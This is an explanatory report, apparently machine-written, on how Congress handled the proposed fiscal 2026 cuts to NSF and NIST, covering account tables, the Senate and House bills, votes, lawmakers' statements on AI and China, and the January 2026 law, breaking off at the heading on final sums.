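# How Congress responded to the proposed fiscal 2026 cuts to NSF and NIST

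## The cuts the president requested in 2025

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are United States federal agencies that support research. NSF gives most of its money to universities as grants, while NIST runs its own laboratories and helps industry agree on technical standards. In May 2025 President Donald Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57%, from $9,060 million to $3,903.2 million, and NIST's by 28%, from $1,156.9 million to $831.9 million. The request covered fiscal year 2026 (FY2026), which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. His administration had named American leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority, and both agencies work on AI. Congress rejected most of the cuts in a law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026.

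### What NSF and NIST do for AI

NSF pays for AI research that is mostly too early or too general for a company to fund. The agency put $635.65 million into AI in FY2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a short chapter of its budget request. The work includes machine learning, computer vision, robotics, specialized chips and methods for making AI decisions explainable. Since 2019 NSF has funded the National AI Research Institutes, which join universities with companies and public agencies. It also leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power and data.

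NIST keeps the national standards of measurement and provides the means to measure consistently with them (House Science Committee, 2026). For AI, that means working out how to test systems and how far to trust the results. NIST (2026) lists AI among its priority technologies and says it aims to improve trustworthy AI and help American industry adopt it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models and works on standards for them.

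### How a request becomes law

A president's budget request is a proposal, and Congress can ignore it. The members of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, known as appropriators, write the yearly spending bills. One of these, the Commerce, Justice, Science bill (CJS bill), funds both NSF and NIST. Each committee drafts and votes on its own version and publishes a committee report with instructions to agencies on how to use the money. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text, and a joint explanatory statement takes the place of the two committee reports. Both chambers pass the text and the president signs it. If the bill isn't law by the start of the fiscal year, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually near the previous funding level.

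Congress appropriates by account, a line in the law that gives an agency a fixed sum for a stated purpose. Directions about particular programs usually come in the statements that accompany the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) explains. Neither agency has an account for AI. Most of NSF's AI grants come from Research and Related Activities (the NSF research account), and NIST's AI work is funded from Scientific and Technical Research and Services (the NIST research account). An agency can therefore protect AI inside a shrinking account by cutting everything else in it more deeply, as the administration proposed for NSF.

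### The request, account by account

The FY2025 baseline comes from a continuing resolution that Trump signed on 15 March 2025. It held most accounts in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill at their FY2024 level but removed earmarks, the money Congress assigns to named outside projects at a member's request. NIST's research account lost $223 million in earmarks and its construction account lost $80 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). A NIST budget briefing (2026) shows that the president's request also contained no earmarks for the research account. The proposed cut therefore fell on NIST's own work and programs.

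| Account (millions of dollars) | FY2025 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF** | **9,060.0** | **3,903.2** | **−56.9%** |
| Research and Related Activities, without education | 7,176.5 | 2,987.7 | −58.4% |
| STEM Education | 1,172.0 | 288.4 (inside the research account) | −75.4% |
| Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction | 234.0 | 251.0 | +7.3% |
| Agency Operations and Award Management | 448.0 | 355.0 | −20.8% |
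| Office of the Inspector General | 24.4 | 18.0 | −26.3% |
| National Science Board | 5.1 | 3.0 | −41.1% |
| **NIST** | **1,156.9** | **831.9** | **−28.1%** |
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 857.2 | 707.2 | −17.5% |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | −100% |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0 |

The administration wanted to close the National Science Foundation (NSF) account for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and move what remained of it into the research account. NSF argued that the research account already supported STEM education and that a single structure would be simpler to run, but the plan would also have cut the money by three-quarters. According to the American Educational Research Association (AERA), several core programs would have ended, including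 those for school-age learning and undergraduate teaching.

The merger also makes the research figures easy to misread. The requested research account, which includes education, came to $3,276.2 million. The table in AERA's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies* compares this with the old research account, which excluded education, and reports a cut of 54.3%. On a like-for-like basis, the requested cut was 58.4% for research alone and 60.8% for research and education combined.

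More than half of the proposed NIST cut came from eliminating funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which supports centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers and has little to do with the laboratories. The remaining $150 million came from the research account. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), an earlier edition of the same overview, puts the NIST request at $833.4 million, as do some other sources. The Commerce Department's submission listed $1.5 million more for the research account than the White House's budget appendix, but the cut rounds to 28% either way.

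### Why the NSF cut is sometimes 55.8%

Press reports on 2 May 2025, the day the White House released its outline, gave different figures for the proposed NSF cut. Hiar (2025), in *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades*, reported a cut of nearly 57% and noted that NSF's budget had last been so low in fiscal 2001. *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (Axios, 2025) put the cut at 55.8%. Both reported a request of $3.9 billion but calculated the cut from different baselines.

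The lower percentage comes from the Office of Management and Budget (2025), the White House's budget office, which put NSF's FY2025 funding at $8.8 billion instead of $9.06 billion. In a footnote, the office explained that it had left out $2.9 billion across the whole government that Congress had provided as emergency funding but the president had not accepted as such. Under the March 2025 law, agencies could spend emergency funding only if the president agreed with that designation. On 24 March he agreed for $1,441 million of the $2,000 million in the CJS accounts. The rest included NSF's entire construction account of $234 million, which NSF could not spend. The Congressional Research Service reports that Trump held that Congress had "improperly designated" the money.

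Taking the $234 million out of the baseline reproduces the White House's figure:

- With the construction money: (9,060.0 − 3,903.2) ÷ 9,060.0 = 56.9%
- Without it: (8,826.0 − 3,903.2) ÷ 8,826.0 = 55.8%

The footnote has no breakdown by agency, so the link is an inference, but the figures match to the decimal, which makes another explanation unlikely. The higher figure, 57%, compares the request with what Congress had appropriated, and the lower one compares it with what the White House allowed NSF to spend. The 57% figure is better for judging how Congress treated its own earlier decision. The choice of baseline also changes the size of the only increase in NSF's request, which was for construction. That increase would have been $17 million over the appropriation, but $251 million over the money NSF could use, which was zero.

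### The administration's reasons

The NSF cut was part of a White House proposal to reduce non-defense spending by $163 billion, or 22.6%. Budget director Russell Vought outlined the proposal in a letter to Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and complained of money going to universities "committed to radical gender and climate ideologies". The Office of Management and Budget proposed cutting $3,479 million from NSF's general research and education, targeting climate, clean energy, "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences" and areas of science it considered low priority. One of its examples was a grant to the University of Nebraska to create "affinity groups" for bird watchers. The office proposed cutting a further $1,130 million from programs to broaden participation in science, which it described as diversity programs that should lose all federal money.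 Funding for AI and quantum information science, which uses quantum effects for computing and measurement, would stay at current levels.

The National Science Foundation's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) defends the smaller budget in calmer terms, as a "strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment", with priority for work that complements private research and strengthens the country's technological lead. A reasonable argument for this approach is that, if the government has less to spend, an equal cut everywhere would weaken the fields it cares about most, while a smaller agency that concentrates on AI and quantum research could still do that work at full strength. The construction request fits this argument, since $201 million of the $251 million was for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large computing system for the nation's researchers.

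The stated targets account for only part of the proposed cuts. NSF's social, behavioral and economic sciences had $290.3 million in FY2024, and the administration wanted to cut $196.3 million of it, about 4% of the proposed cut to research and education. The pattern of cuts also does not match the complaint about climate research. Engineering would have lost 75.0% and the mathematical and physical sciences 66.8%, but the geosciences, which include much climate research, would have lost 44.6%. The geosciences figure is lower partly because it includes polar programs, which the administration largely spared. Without them, the geosciences cut is 63%, according to the summary tables in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, which is still below the cut for engineering. Most of the savings therefore had to come from science that the White House called low priority but did not specify.

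The Office of Management and Budget justified the NIST cut in two sentences, writing that NIST had funded curricula that advanced a "radical climate agenda" and that its Circular Economy Program spread environmental alarm through university grants. The office mentioned neither AI nor the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, although the partnership made up $175 million of the $325 million proposed cut. In October, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, gave a reason for ending the partnership, writing in a letter that it was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities", referring to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter appears in IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation*.

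### How much AI work would have survived

On paper, the request fully protected NSF's funding for AI and quantum information science. The agency requested $655.23 million for AI, 3.1% more than in FY2024, and $231.15 million for quantum information science, 0.4% more. It planned to continue the AI institutes and the NAIRR pilot. AI's share of the NSF budget would have risen from 7% to 17%, while everything else at the agency shrank by 61%. Axios called level funding technically a cut. With inflation near 3% a year, AI's 3.1% increase over two years would also have been a small cut in real terms.

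The request would have cut AI funding in computer science, the directorate that spends the most on AI, from $342.18 million to $284.54 million, according to the National Science Foundation. AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology, from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences, and from $73.07 million to $90.07 million in the mathematical and physical sciences. The proposal would thus have moved money from building AI methods toward using AI in other sciences, or at least toward the directorates that do so.

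Funding for computer science as a whole would have fallen 65.0%, from $989.35 million to $346.27 million. Excluding AI, it would have fallen 90%, from $647 million to about $62 million. These figures use NSF's own labels, and a project that counts as AI may also count as, say, cybersecurity, so the true loss outside AI is less certain. Even so, research on networks, software and the theory of computing would have had very little money left. The request would also have cut several neighboring technologies that NSF listed as "key areas", including semiconductors by 53.9% and advanced manufacturing by 64.6%.

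Whether AI research can thrive under such a budget depends on how much it needs related fields. NSF's description of AI in the request includes mathematics, linguistics, cognitive science, economics and philosophy. The request raised AI funding in mathematics and the social sciences, but those grants would have gone to departments that were losing two-thirds of their NSF support.

The White House's May outline did not give NIST's AI work comparable protection and included no AI figure for the agency. The research account that funds that work faced a 17.5% cut.

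### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which gave both agencies more to do. The plan called for the NAIRR pilot to obtain more computing power, models and data from technology companies, and for a lean, lasting organization to run NAIRR for a growing number of researchers. NSF was also to invest in automated laboratories and AI test facilities, and to work with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, on making AI systems easier to interpret and control.

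NIST's tasks included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The White House asked CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. NIST and CAISI were also to publish guidance so that other federal agencies could run their own evaluations. The plan gave no dollar amounts for these tasks, and the White House did not raise its budget request for either agency to cover them.

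The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its CJS bill on 17 July, six days before the administration's AI plan came out, so its vote was not a reply to the plan. Senators already knew the administration's general aims, since Trump had signed an executive order on AI leadership in January and the White House had asked the public for ideas for the plan in February. When the House committee voted in September, its members could read both the plan's list of tasks and the request to cut the agencies that would carry them out.

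## The Senate bill of July 2025

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its CJS bill, S. 2354, on 17 July 2025. It would give NSF $9,000 million, which is $60 million less than in FY2025 and about 1% of the $5,156.8 million cut Trump had requested. The committee accepted none of the proposed cut to NIST, whose total would rise by 39% to $1,604.5 million. Most of that increase was earmarks, and NIST's funding without them would grow by 3.5%.

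### NSF's accounts

| Account (millions of dollars) | FY2025 | Senate bill | Change | Change Trump requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF** | **9,060.0** | **9,000.0** | **−60.0** | **−5,156.8** |
| Research and Related Activities | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 0 | −4,188.8 |
| STEM Education | 1,172.0 | 1,000.0 | −172.0 | −883.6 |
| Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction | 234.0 | 350.0 | +116.0 | +17.0 |
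| Agency Operations and Award Management | 448.0 | 444.0 | −4.0 | −93.0 |
| Office of the Inspector General | 24.4 | 24.4 | 0 | −6.4 |
| National Science Board | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 | −2.1 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee explained its choices in Senate Report 119-44, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). The committee kept the research account at exactly its FY2025 level, which would still be a small cut after inflation.

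Education fared worst, with a cut of $172 million, about a fifth of what Trump wanted. The committee kept it as a separate account, though the administration wanted to fold it into research. The committee gave no reason for the cut in its report's section on STEM education. The remaining $1 billion included $285 million for graduate fellowships, which the committee considered enough for 2,000 new awards.

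The construction account would pay for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, the rebuilding of Antarctic stations and $90 million of medium-sized research equipment. Its $116 million increase is measured against the $234 million that Trump withheld from NSF in FY2025. Without that sum in the baseline, the Senate bill would raise NSF's budget by $174 million, or 2%. *Congress advancing budgets for NSF, NASA, Commerce* (2025), an American Institute of Physics newsletter, described the $9 billion as a slight cut or a slight increase, depending on the baseline.

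### NIST's increase was mostly earmarks

| Account (millions of dollars) | FY2025 | Senate bill | Earmarks in the bill | Senate bill without earmarks | Change without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST** | **1,156.9** | **1,604.5** | **407.4** | **1,197.2** | **+40.2** |
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 857.2 | 1,006.6 | 149.5 | 857.2 | 0 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 | 0 |
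| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 385.9 | 257.9 | 128.0 | +40.2 |

The earmark figures are sums of the projects listed at the end of the Senate Appropriations Committee's report. Earmarks in the research account total $149,469,000, which is the entire increase, so NIST's laboratories would get the same as in FY2025. The only new money for NIST itself was $40.2 million for maintenance and major repairs.

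Most of the earmarked money had little to do with NIST's work. The ten construction projects included $70 million for a bioscience center at the University of Louisville, $45 million for a health science complex at the University of Maine and $36 million for the University of Kansas Cancer Center. Four senators requested $283 million of the $407.4 million. They were Mitch McConnell of Kentucky; Patty Murray of Washington, the full committee's senior Democrat; Jerry Moran of Kansas, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the CJS bill; and Susan Collins of Maine, who chaired the full committee.

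*Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025), a press release from the Senate Appropriations Committee, presented the full $1.6 billion as money to help keep the United States ahead in fields such as quantum information science and AI. This was misleading, because a quarter of the sum was for outside projects, many of them in medicine, agriculture or general manufacturing. Five of the research earmarks, totaling $9.8 million, did have AI in their titles.

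By keeping funding level, the committee still rejected the request, which would have cut $150 million from the research account. It also kept the Manufacturing Extension Partnership at $175 million and barred NIST from spending anything on plans to reduce the number of its centers.

### Instructions on AI

The committee told NSF to spend at least as much on AI research as in FY2024, writing that it was important to "maintain leadership in AI". If the committee and NSF count AI spending the same way, that minimum was about $20 million lower than Trump's request. Senators added $5.1 billion to the request but set aside almost none of it for AI.

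NAIRR, the computing resource for researchers, would get $30 million for its pilot. The committee wanted a briefing within 90 days on how the pilot was going, what a full version would need and how much it would cost in later years. It also encouraged NSF to fund research into how AI models reach their decisions and to train scientists to use AI tools appropriately.

NIST's CAISI would get $6 million, less than the five earmarks with AI in their titles. Funding for NIST's other AI research would stay at its FY2024 level. NIST was to give priority to AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and to test them partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Senate Appropriations Committee named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before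 release, and to work toward doing so with companies during FY2026.

The senators also wanted NIST to assess advanced models from foreign adversaries, including China, compare them with American ones and regularly publish unclassified findings. Six days later, the White House's AI Action Plan assigned similar work to CAISI. The senators and the administration largely agreed on testing powerful models and monitoring Chinese ones, but neither committed much money to the work.

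According to the Congressional Research Service, NSF's request prioritized three "critical activities": AI, quantum information science, and the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which helps turn research into products. The Senate committee supported the directorate and offered up to $200 million for its regional innovation program. But it reminded NSF that the directorate's success would depend partly on "foundational basic research provided by scientific disciplines across the research spectrum". Elsewhere, the committee called NSF's disciplines "part of a balanced whole".

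By the same reasoning, a protected AI budget would lose some of its value if NSF cut neighboring fields as deeply as the administration planned. The committee did not make this connection to AI.

### The programs the White House had singled out

Much of the funding in the Senate bill went to science not closely linked to AI, including programs the White House had attacked by name. The committee told NSF to give its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences at least its FY2024 funding and praised the directorate's research on public health, security and education. The committee also continued to support programs that bring underrepresented groups into science. NIST's Circular Economy Program would also keep at least its FY2024 funding.

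Senators also opposed the administration's proposal to close one of the two detectors of LIGO, the observatory that first measured gravitational waves. They wrote that closing it would "completely undermine" Nobel Prize-winning work and provided at least $49 million to run both detectors.

The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected that NSF and the Commerce Department had sent Congress no substantive plans for spending their FY2025 funds, though the March 2025 law required them. It responded by restricting the agencies' freedom to move money between accounts, and it also required 90 days' notice of any planned layoffs. This concern about control of spending did not depend on senators' views of AI or China, and the committee applied the same restriction to NASA.

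### The markup and the FBI

The disagreement behind the final 19–10 vote was over the location of the FBI's headquarters. When the committee first took up the bill on 10 July, it adopted an amendment from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the CJS subcommittee, that would have stopped the administration from moving the headquarters anywhere except Greenbelt, Maryland. The bill at first had a majority of 21–6, but Republicans then switched their votes to no because of the amendment, according to the Space Foundation's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Markup* (2025). Collins called a recess that lasted a week.

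On 17 July senators voted 15–14 to remove the amendment and then approved the bill, as Axios (2025) reported. All 15 Republicans voted for the bill, along with four Democrats: Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff. The other ten Democrats, including Murray and Van Hollen, voted against it.

Science funding does not explain the Democratic opposition. The bill included $9 billion for NSF on both days, and at least six Democrats must have backed it in the first count, since the Republicans had only 15 votes. Van Hollen praised the bill's funding after voting against it.

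The committee did divide over science on another amendment, in which Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed restoring NSF grants that the administration had terminated. Moran objected, and the amendment failed 14–15, which matches the committee's split of 14 Democrats and 15 Republicans. The senators had written in their report that they were "dismayed" by the cancellation of NSF research programs for undergraduates. Republican appropriators seem to have been willing to defend NSF's next budget but not to force the agency to reverse decisions it had already made.

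### What senators said about AI and China

At the first markup, Moran called the NSF reduction a "minimal cut" and said the bill was "as close to being normal as what this committee would do", according to Axios' *FBI headquarters dispute holds up the Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025). In the committee's press release a week later, he thanked colleagues for helping to "support scientific research, and improve our economic competitiveness" while making "targeted reductions in spending". He mentioned neither AI nor China in these remarks.

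Collins said in the same release that the bill funded research in fields "necessary to ensure the United States remains competitive with China". She did not name AI, which is presumably one of those fields, and her argument covers many others.

*Van Hollen Statement on Committee Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science* criticizes the president's proposal in a sentence that does not mention AI or China: "We rejected the reckless, meat ax cuts proposed in the Trump budget."

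The committee's unsigned summaries mentioned AI more readily than the senators did. The press release listed it among the fields that both NSF and NIST would support. A second summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, is so critical of Trump that the Democratic side probably wrote it. It called the NSF request "ludicrous" at a time when "our global competitors are doubling down on their investments", and said the Senate's money would help the economy through AI, quantum research and other work. Its passages on NSF and NIST mentioned AI but not China. It also made a more traditional case for NSF, estimating that the bill would support more than 10,000 new grants and 300,000 scientists, technicians, teachers and students.

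The committee report mentions AI and China together when it instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. That passage explains why senators wanted CAISI to do that work, but it has little bearing on why they restored billions to NSF. Press statements are also weak evidence of motive, since politicians choose reasons that will appeal to their audience. Even so, if AI had been the main reason for rejecting the cuts, Moran or Collins would probably have mentioned it when they presented the bill.

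A group of senators had asked the appropriators in a letter for at least $9.9 billion for NSF, $840 million more than in FY2025. The committee settled on $9 billion, compared with $7 billion in the House bill, as reported in AERA's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals* (2025).

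## The House bill of July to September 2025

The House Appropriations Committee accepted about 40% of the cut that Trump wanted for NSF, while the Senate committee had accepted about 1%. The House Commerce, Justice, Science bill, H.R. 5342, would give NSF $7 billion, $2.06 billion (22.7%) less than in FY2025. NIST's total would rise by 11% to $1,279.8 million, but earmarks account for more than the whole increase. NIST's own research would lose $149 million, almost exactly the cut the administration had requested.

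### Where the House added money to NSF

| Account (millions of dollars) | FY2025 | Request | House bill | House bill against FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF** | **9,060.0** | **3,903.2** | **7,000.0** | **−22.7%** |
| Research and Related Activities, with STEM education | 8,348.5 | 3,276.2 | 6,373.0 | −23.7% |
| Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction | 234.0 | 251.0 | 251.0 | +7.3% |
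| Operations and Award Management | 448.0 | 355.0 | 355.0 | −20.8% |
| Office of the Inspector General | 24.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 | −26.3% |
| National Science Board | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −41.1% |

The committee adopted the president's figures for the four smaller accounts. It put all of the $3,097 million it added to the request into the research account, nearly doubling his proposed amount for that account.

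It also agreed to end the separate account for STEM education. In House Report 119-272, the committee report on the bill, the members wrote that "the Committee accepts" the White House's request to fold that account into research, as the Congressional Research Service notes. As with the request, the merger makes the research cut easy to understate. Compared with the FY2025 research account alone, $6,373 million looks like a cut of 11.2%. The fair comparison adds the two FY2025 accounts together:

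- FY2025 research and education: 7,176.5 + 1,172.0 = 8,348.5
- Cut in the House bill: (8,348.5 − 6,373.0) ÷ 8,348.5 = 23.7%

The committee set no separate sum for education, so the size of the research cut would depend on how much NSF spent on education. Research would fall by 15.2% if NSF cut education to the $288.4 million it had requested, or by 27.5% if it kept education at $1,172 million. NSF's request makes the smaller research cut, and the deeper education cut, more likely.

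The Congressional Research Service puts the whole bill $2,190 million below FY2025, and NSF's cut equals 94% of that difference. Cuts and increases elsewhere in the bill almost canceled out. For example, the FBI would lose $543 million, while state and local law enforcement would gain $461 million.

### Why NIST's increase was a cut

The House bill would put NIST $122.8 million above its FY2025 level, according to *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), a summary by the House Appropriations Committee's Republican majority. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote of "needed funding boosts" for the agency. But Grace Meng of New York, the senior Democrat on the CJS subcommittee, spoke of "massive cuts" to NIST in *Ranking Member Meng’s Remarks at the Full Committee Markup* (2025).

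The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025) explains the difference. It provides $980 million for the NIST research account but reserves $271,572,366 of that for earmarks, which House Report 119-272 lists project by project. NIST could not move the earmarked money to anything else.

| Account (millions of dollars) | FY2025 | Request | House bill | House bill without earmarks | Change without earmarks |
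|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST** | **1,156.9** | **831.9** | **1,279.8** | **1,008.2** | **−148.7** |
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 857.2 | 707.2 | 980.0 | 708.4 | −148.7 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0 |

The FY2025 research account contained no earmarks, so its $857.2 million compares directly with the $708.4 million that the House bill leaves for NIST's own research. That is a cut of 17.4%, $1.2 million smaller than the one Trump requested. (Changes are calculated before rounding.) Meng did not explain her calculation, but this is presumably the cut she meant, since no other NIST account would shrink. "Massive" is a strong word for it, though she was right that funding would fall.

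The House rejected the proposed cut to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which has little to do with AI, and kept it at its full $175 million. It accepted the cut to the account that pays for NIST's AI work, which lost a sixth of its money. The earmarks in that account cost almost twice as much as avoiding the cut to NIST's research would have, so the committee was not simply short of funds for it.

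### An order to put national security first

The Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) describes the instructions in House Report 119-272. The committee told NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing. It set aside $25 million for NAIRR, $5 million less than the Senate committee did. The report also covers research on AI and society.

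The effect of the national security order is hard to judge because the bill does not divide the research account among NSF's fields. If NSF had obeyed by giving AI the $655 million in its own request, the rest of the agency would have had about 25% less than before, compared with 61% less under the president's budget. A 25% cut would still have forced NSF to drop many grants, but it would have left far more of the research around AI in place.

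The order also outlasted the bill's $7 billion. *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, explains that the instructions in both committees' reports carried over into the final agreement unless the negotiators said otherwise.

### The votes

The CJS subcommittee approved the bill 9–6 on 15 July 2025. Members offered no amendments, according to the Space Foundation's *House Committee on Appropriations Subcommittee Markup of Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice*. The full committee published the bill's text and report on 23 July (AAMC, *House Appropriations Committee Releases NSF Spending Bill Text, Report*) but put off its vote until after the August recess. On 10 September it approved the bill 34–28, along party lines (Bloomberg Government, *House Republicans Advance Justice, Science Agency Budget Cuts*, 2025).

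The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day in July as the House report, so the committee had presumably written its AI instructions without seeing the finished plan. Members had seven weeks to read it before acting in September, but they did not change either agency's total.

The House Appropriations Committee adopted several amendments on NSF in September. AAMC's *House Appropriations Committee Approves FY26 NSF Spending Bill* describes one directing NSF to keep supporting efforts to recruit and retain Hispanic students in STEM. Although the bill also banned funding for diversity, equity and inclusion efforts, the amendment suggests that at least some Republicans did not want every program of this kind to disappear. The full House never voted on the bill, H.R. 5342, and in January 2026 it backed $8.75 billion for NSF instead.

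### What House members said about science, AI and China

House Republicans talked about China more than the senators had, but mostly when discussing space and the protection of technology. Hal Rogers of Kentucky, who chaired the CJS subcommittee, said in July that the bill "makes strategic investments in several agencies while appropriately reducing others", according to a transcript on Dailymotion. He turned first to drug enforcement, prisons and local police, and later said that NASA would help ensure that "America maintains a competitive advantage over China".

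In remarks published by the House Appropriations Committee, its chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, named "driving American leadership in science and innovation" as one of the bill's priorities. The Space Foundation's *U.S. House Appropriations Committee Full Committee Markup* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the bill "takes a firm stand against Communist China’s efforts to steal U.S. technology". Neither man connected China with AI research or NSF in these passages.

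The House Appropriations Committee's Republican summary did make the connection to AI. Under a heading about countering China, it listed investment in "emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, quantum, and advanced manufacturing". The same list included NASA's Artemis program to return astronauts to the Moon and the revival of the China Initiative, a Justice Department effort against economic espionage. The committee gave no dollar figure for the AI investment.

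The funding levels follow the speeches fairly closely. The committee rejected Trump's proposed $6 billion cut to NASA and kept the agency's budget at $24.8 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces limits on exports of sensitive technology, would get $303 million, a 59% increase that matched the president's request. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told lawmakers that a bigger budget was a matter of national security in the global AI race, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025). In the House bill, the argument about AI and China accompanied more money for keeping American technology from China, but not for the agencies that support AI research.

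Democrats defended science in broader terms. Meng said the bill "disinvests in the scientific research that drives American innovation" and called this perhaps its most shortsighted feature. She warned that the loss of STEM education would affect the people who decide whether America "continues to be a leader or becomes a follower". She mentioned AI once, as a technology NIST works on, and did not name China. When she described other countries "racing forward", her examples were space exploration and climate science.

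Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the full committee's senior Democrat, focused on the weather service. The Space Foundation reports that at the September meeting she asked whether anyone had come to her colleagues' town halls to complain that it had "too many meteorologists". She treated the bill as one more Republican attack on American scientists. In July she had argued that cuts to the weather service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, would help America's adversaries stay ahead in science and education.

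### Concentrated or broad funding

The disagreement between the parties was partly about the size of the budget and partly about how science produces useful technology.

Rogers's phrase about strategic investments points to the best argument for the House bill. This argument is close to the administration's case for a smaller NSF. Falling behind China in AI or quantum computing could harm national security more than falling behind in most other subjects, so it makes sense to protect those fields and let others shrink. The House bill also made much smaller cuts than the administration requested. With $6,373 million for research and education, NSF could have paid for all its planned AI work and still supported a wide range of other science.

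Supporters of broad funding reply that Congress cannot protect the strategic fields separately. AI research needs mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, and NSF's budget lists much of their training under education or research in other subjects. Cuts there would do little visible harm to AI in the first year, since the researchers already exist, but would cause a shortage later, when fewer students had finished their training. Congress also cannot predict which field will produce the next important method.

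Universities made a similar argument when the bill came out. In its *Statement on FY2026 CJS Appropriations Bill* (2025), the Science Coalition warned that cutting basic research by nearly a quarter would weaken "our industry-leading technological innovation". The coalition represents research universities, which would lose much of the money.

A letter to Rogers and Meng, published by AAU, an association of research universities, had asked for at least $10.18 billion for NSF. It said this would help the country lead in "emerging technologies that are key to economic security and our national defense". The Republicans' reasoning was similar, but the House bill would have provided $3.18 billion less. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in FY2026, though an authorization does not itself provide money. The House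 bill would have supplied 39% of the authorized amount.

Concern about competition therefore cannot settle how much NSF should get, which depends more on how much AI relies on other research and how soon a loss of training would do harm. The case for broad funding seems stronger on education, because the House told NSF to favor AI while ending the separate account that had paid to train future researchers. It is weaker as a defense of every current program, since some NSF research surely has little to do with AI or any other strategic technology, and Meng did not say what she would cut to pay for more science.

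The House bill also did little to concentrate funding on AI. It set no minimum for AI spending, although the Senate committee did, and it cut the NIST account that pays for testing AI systems. House appropriators gave NSF a ranked list of priorities and a smaller budget, but left most of the choices to an administration that had wanted to cut the agency by more than half.

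## The law of January 2026 and what followed

The final law for FY2026 came much closer to the Senate's figure for NSF than to the House's. It provided $8,750 million, 3.4% less than in FY2025 but more than twice what Trump had requested. NIST's total rose by 60% to $1,847.1 million, though its funding without earmarks grew by only 2.3%. But NSF ended the fiscal year with $1 billion or more unspent, and it planned much deeper cuts to most of its research directorates than appropriators had allowed.

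### From the shutdown to the president's signature

Congress had not passed a CJS bill when FY2026 began on 1 October 2025, and the government shut down for 43 days in a dispute mainly about health insurance subsidies. The continuing resolution that ended the shutdown ran until 30 January 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

Negotiators published an agreed text on 5 January. It combined the CJS bill with two others, one for energy and water and one for the Interior Department and environmental agencies. The White House announced its support on 7 January, although the package gave NSF $4,847 million more than the president had requested. The House passed it 397–28 the next day, and the Senate passed it 82–15 a week later. Trump signed it on 23 January as Public Law 119-74.

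Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. They are weak evidence of members' views on science, because each chamber voted once on all three bills together and defeat would have brought another shutdown closer. But most House Republicans voted for $8.75 billion for NSF, four months after their colleagues on the Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion.

### The final sums

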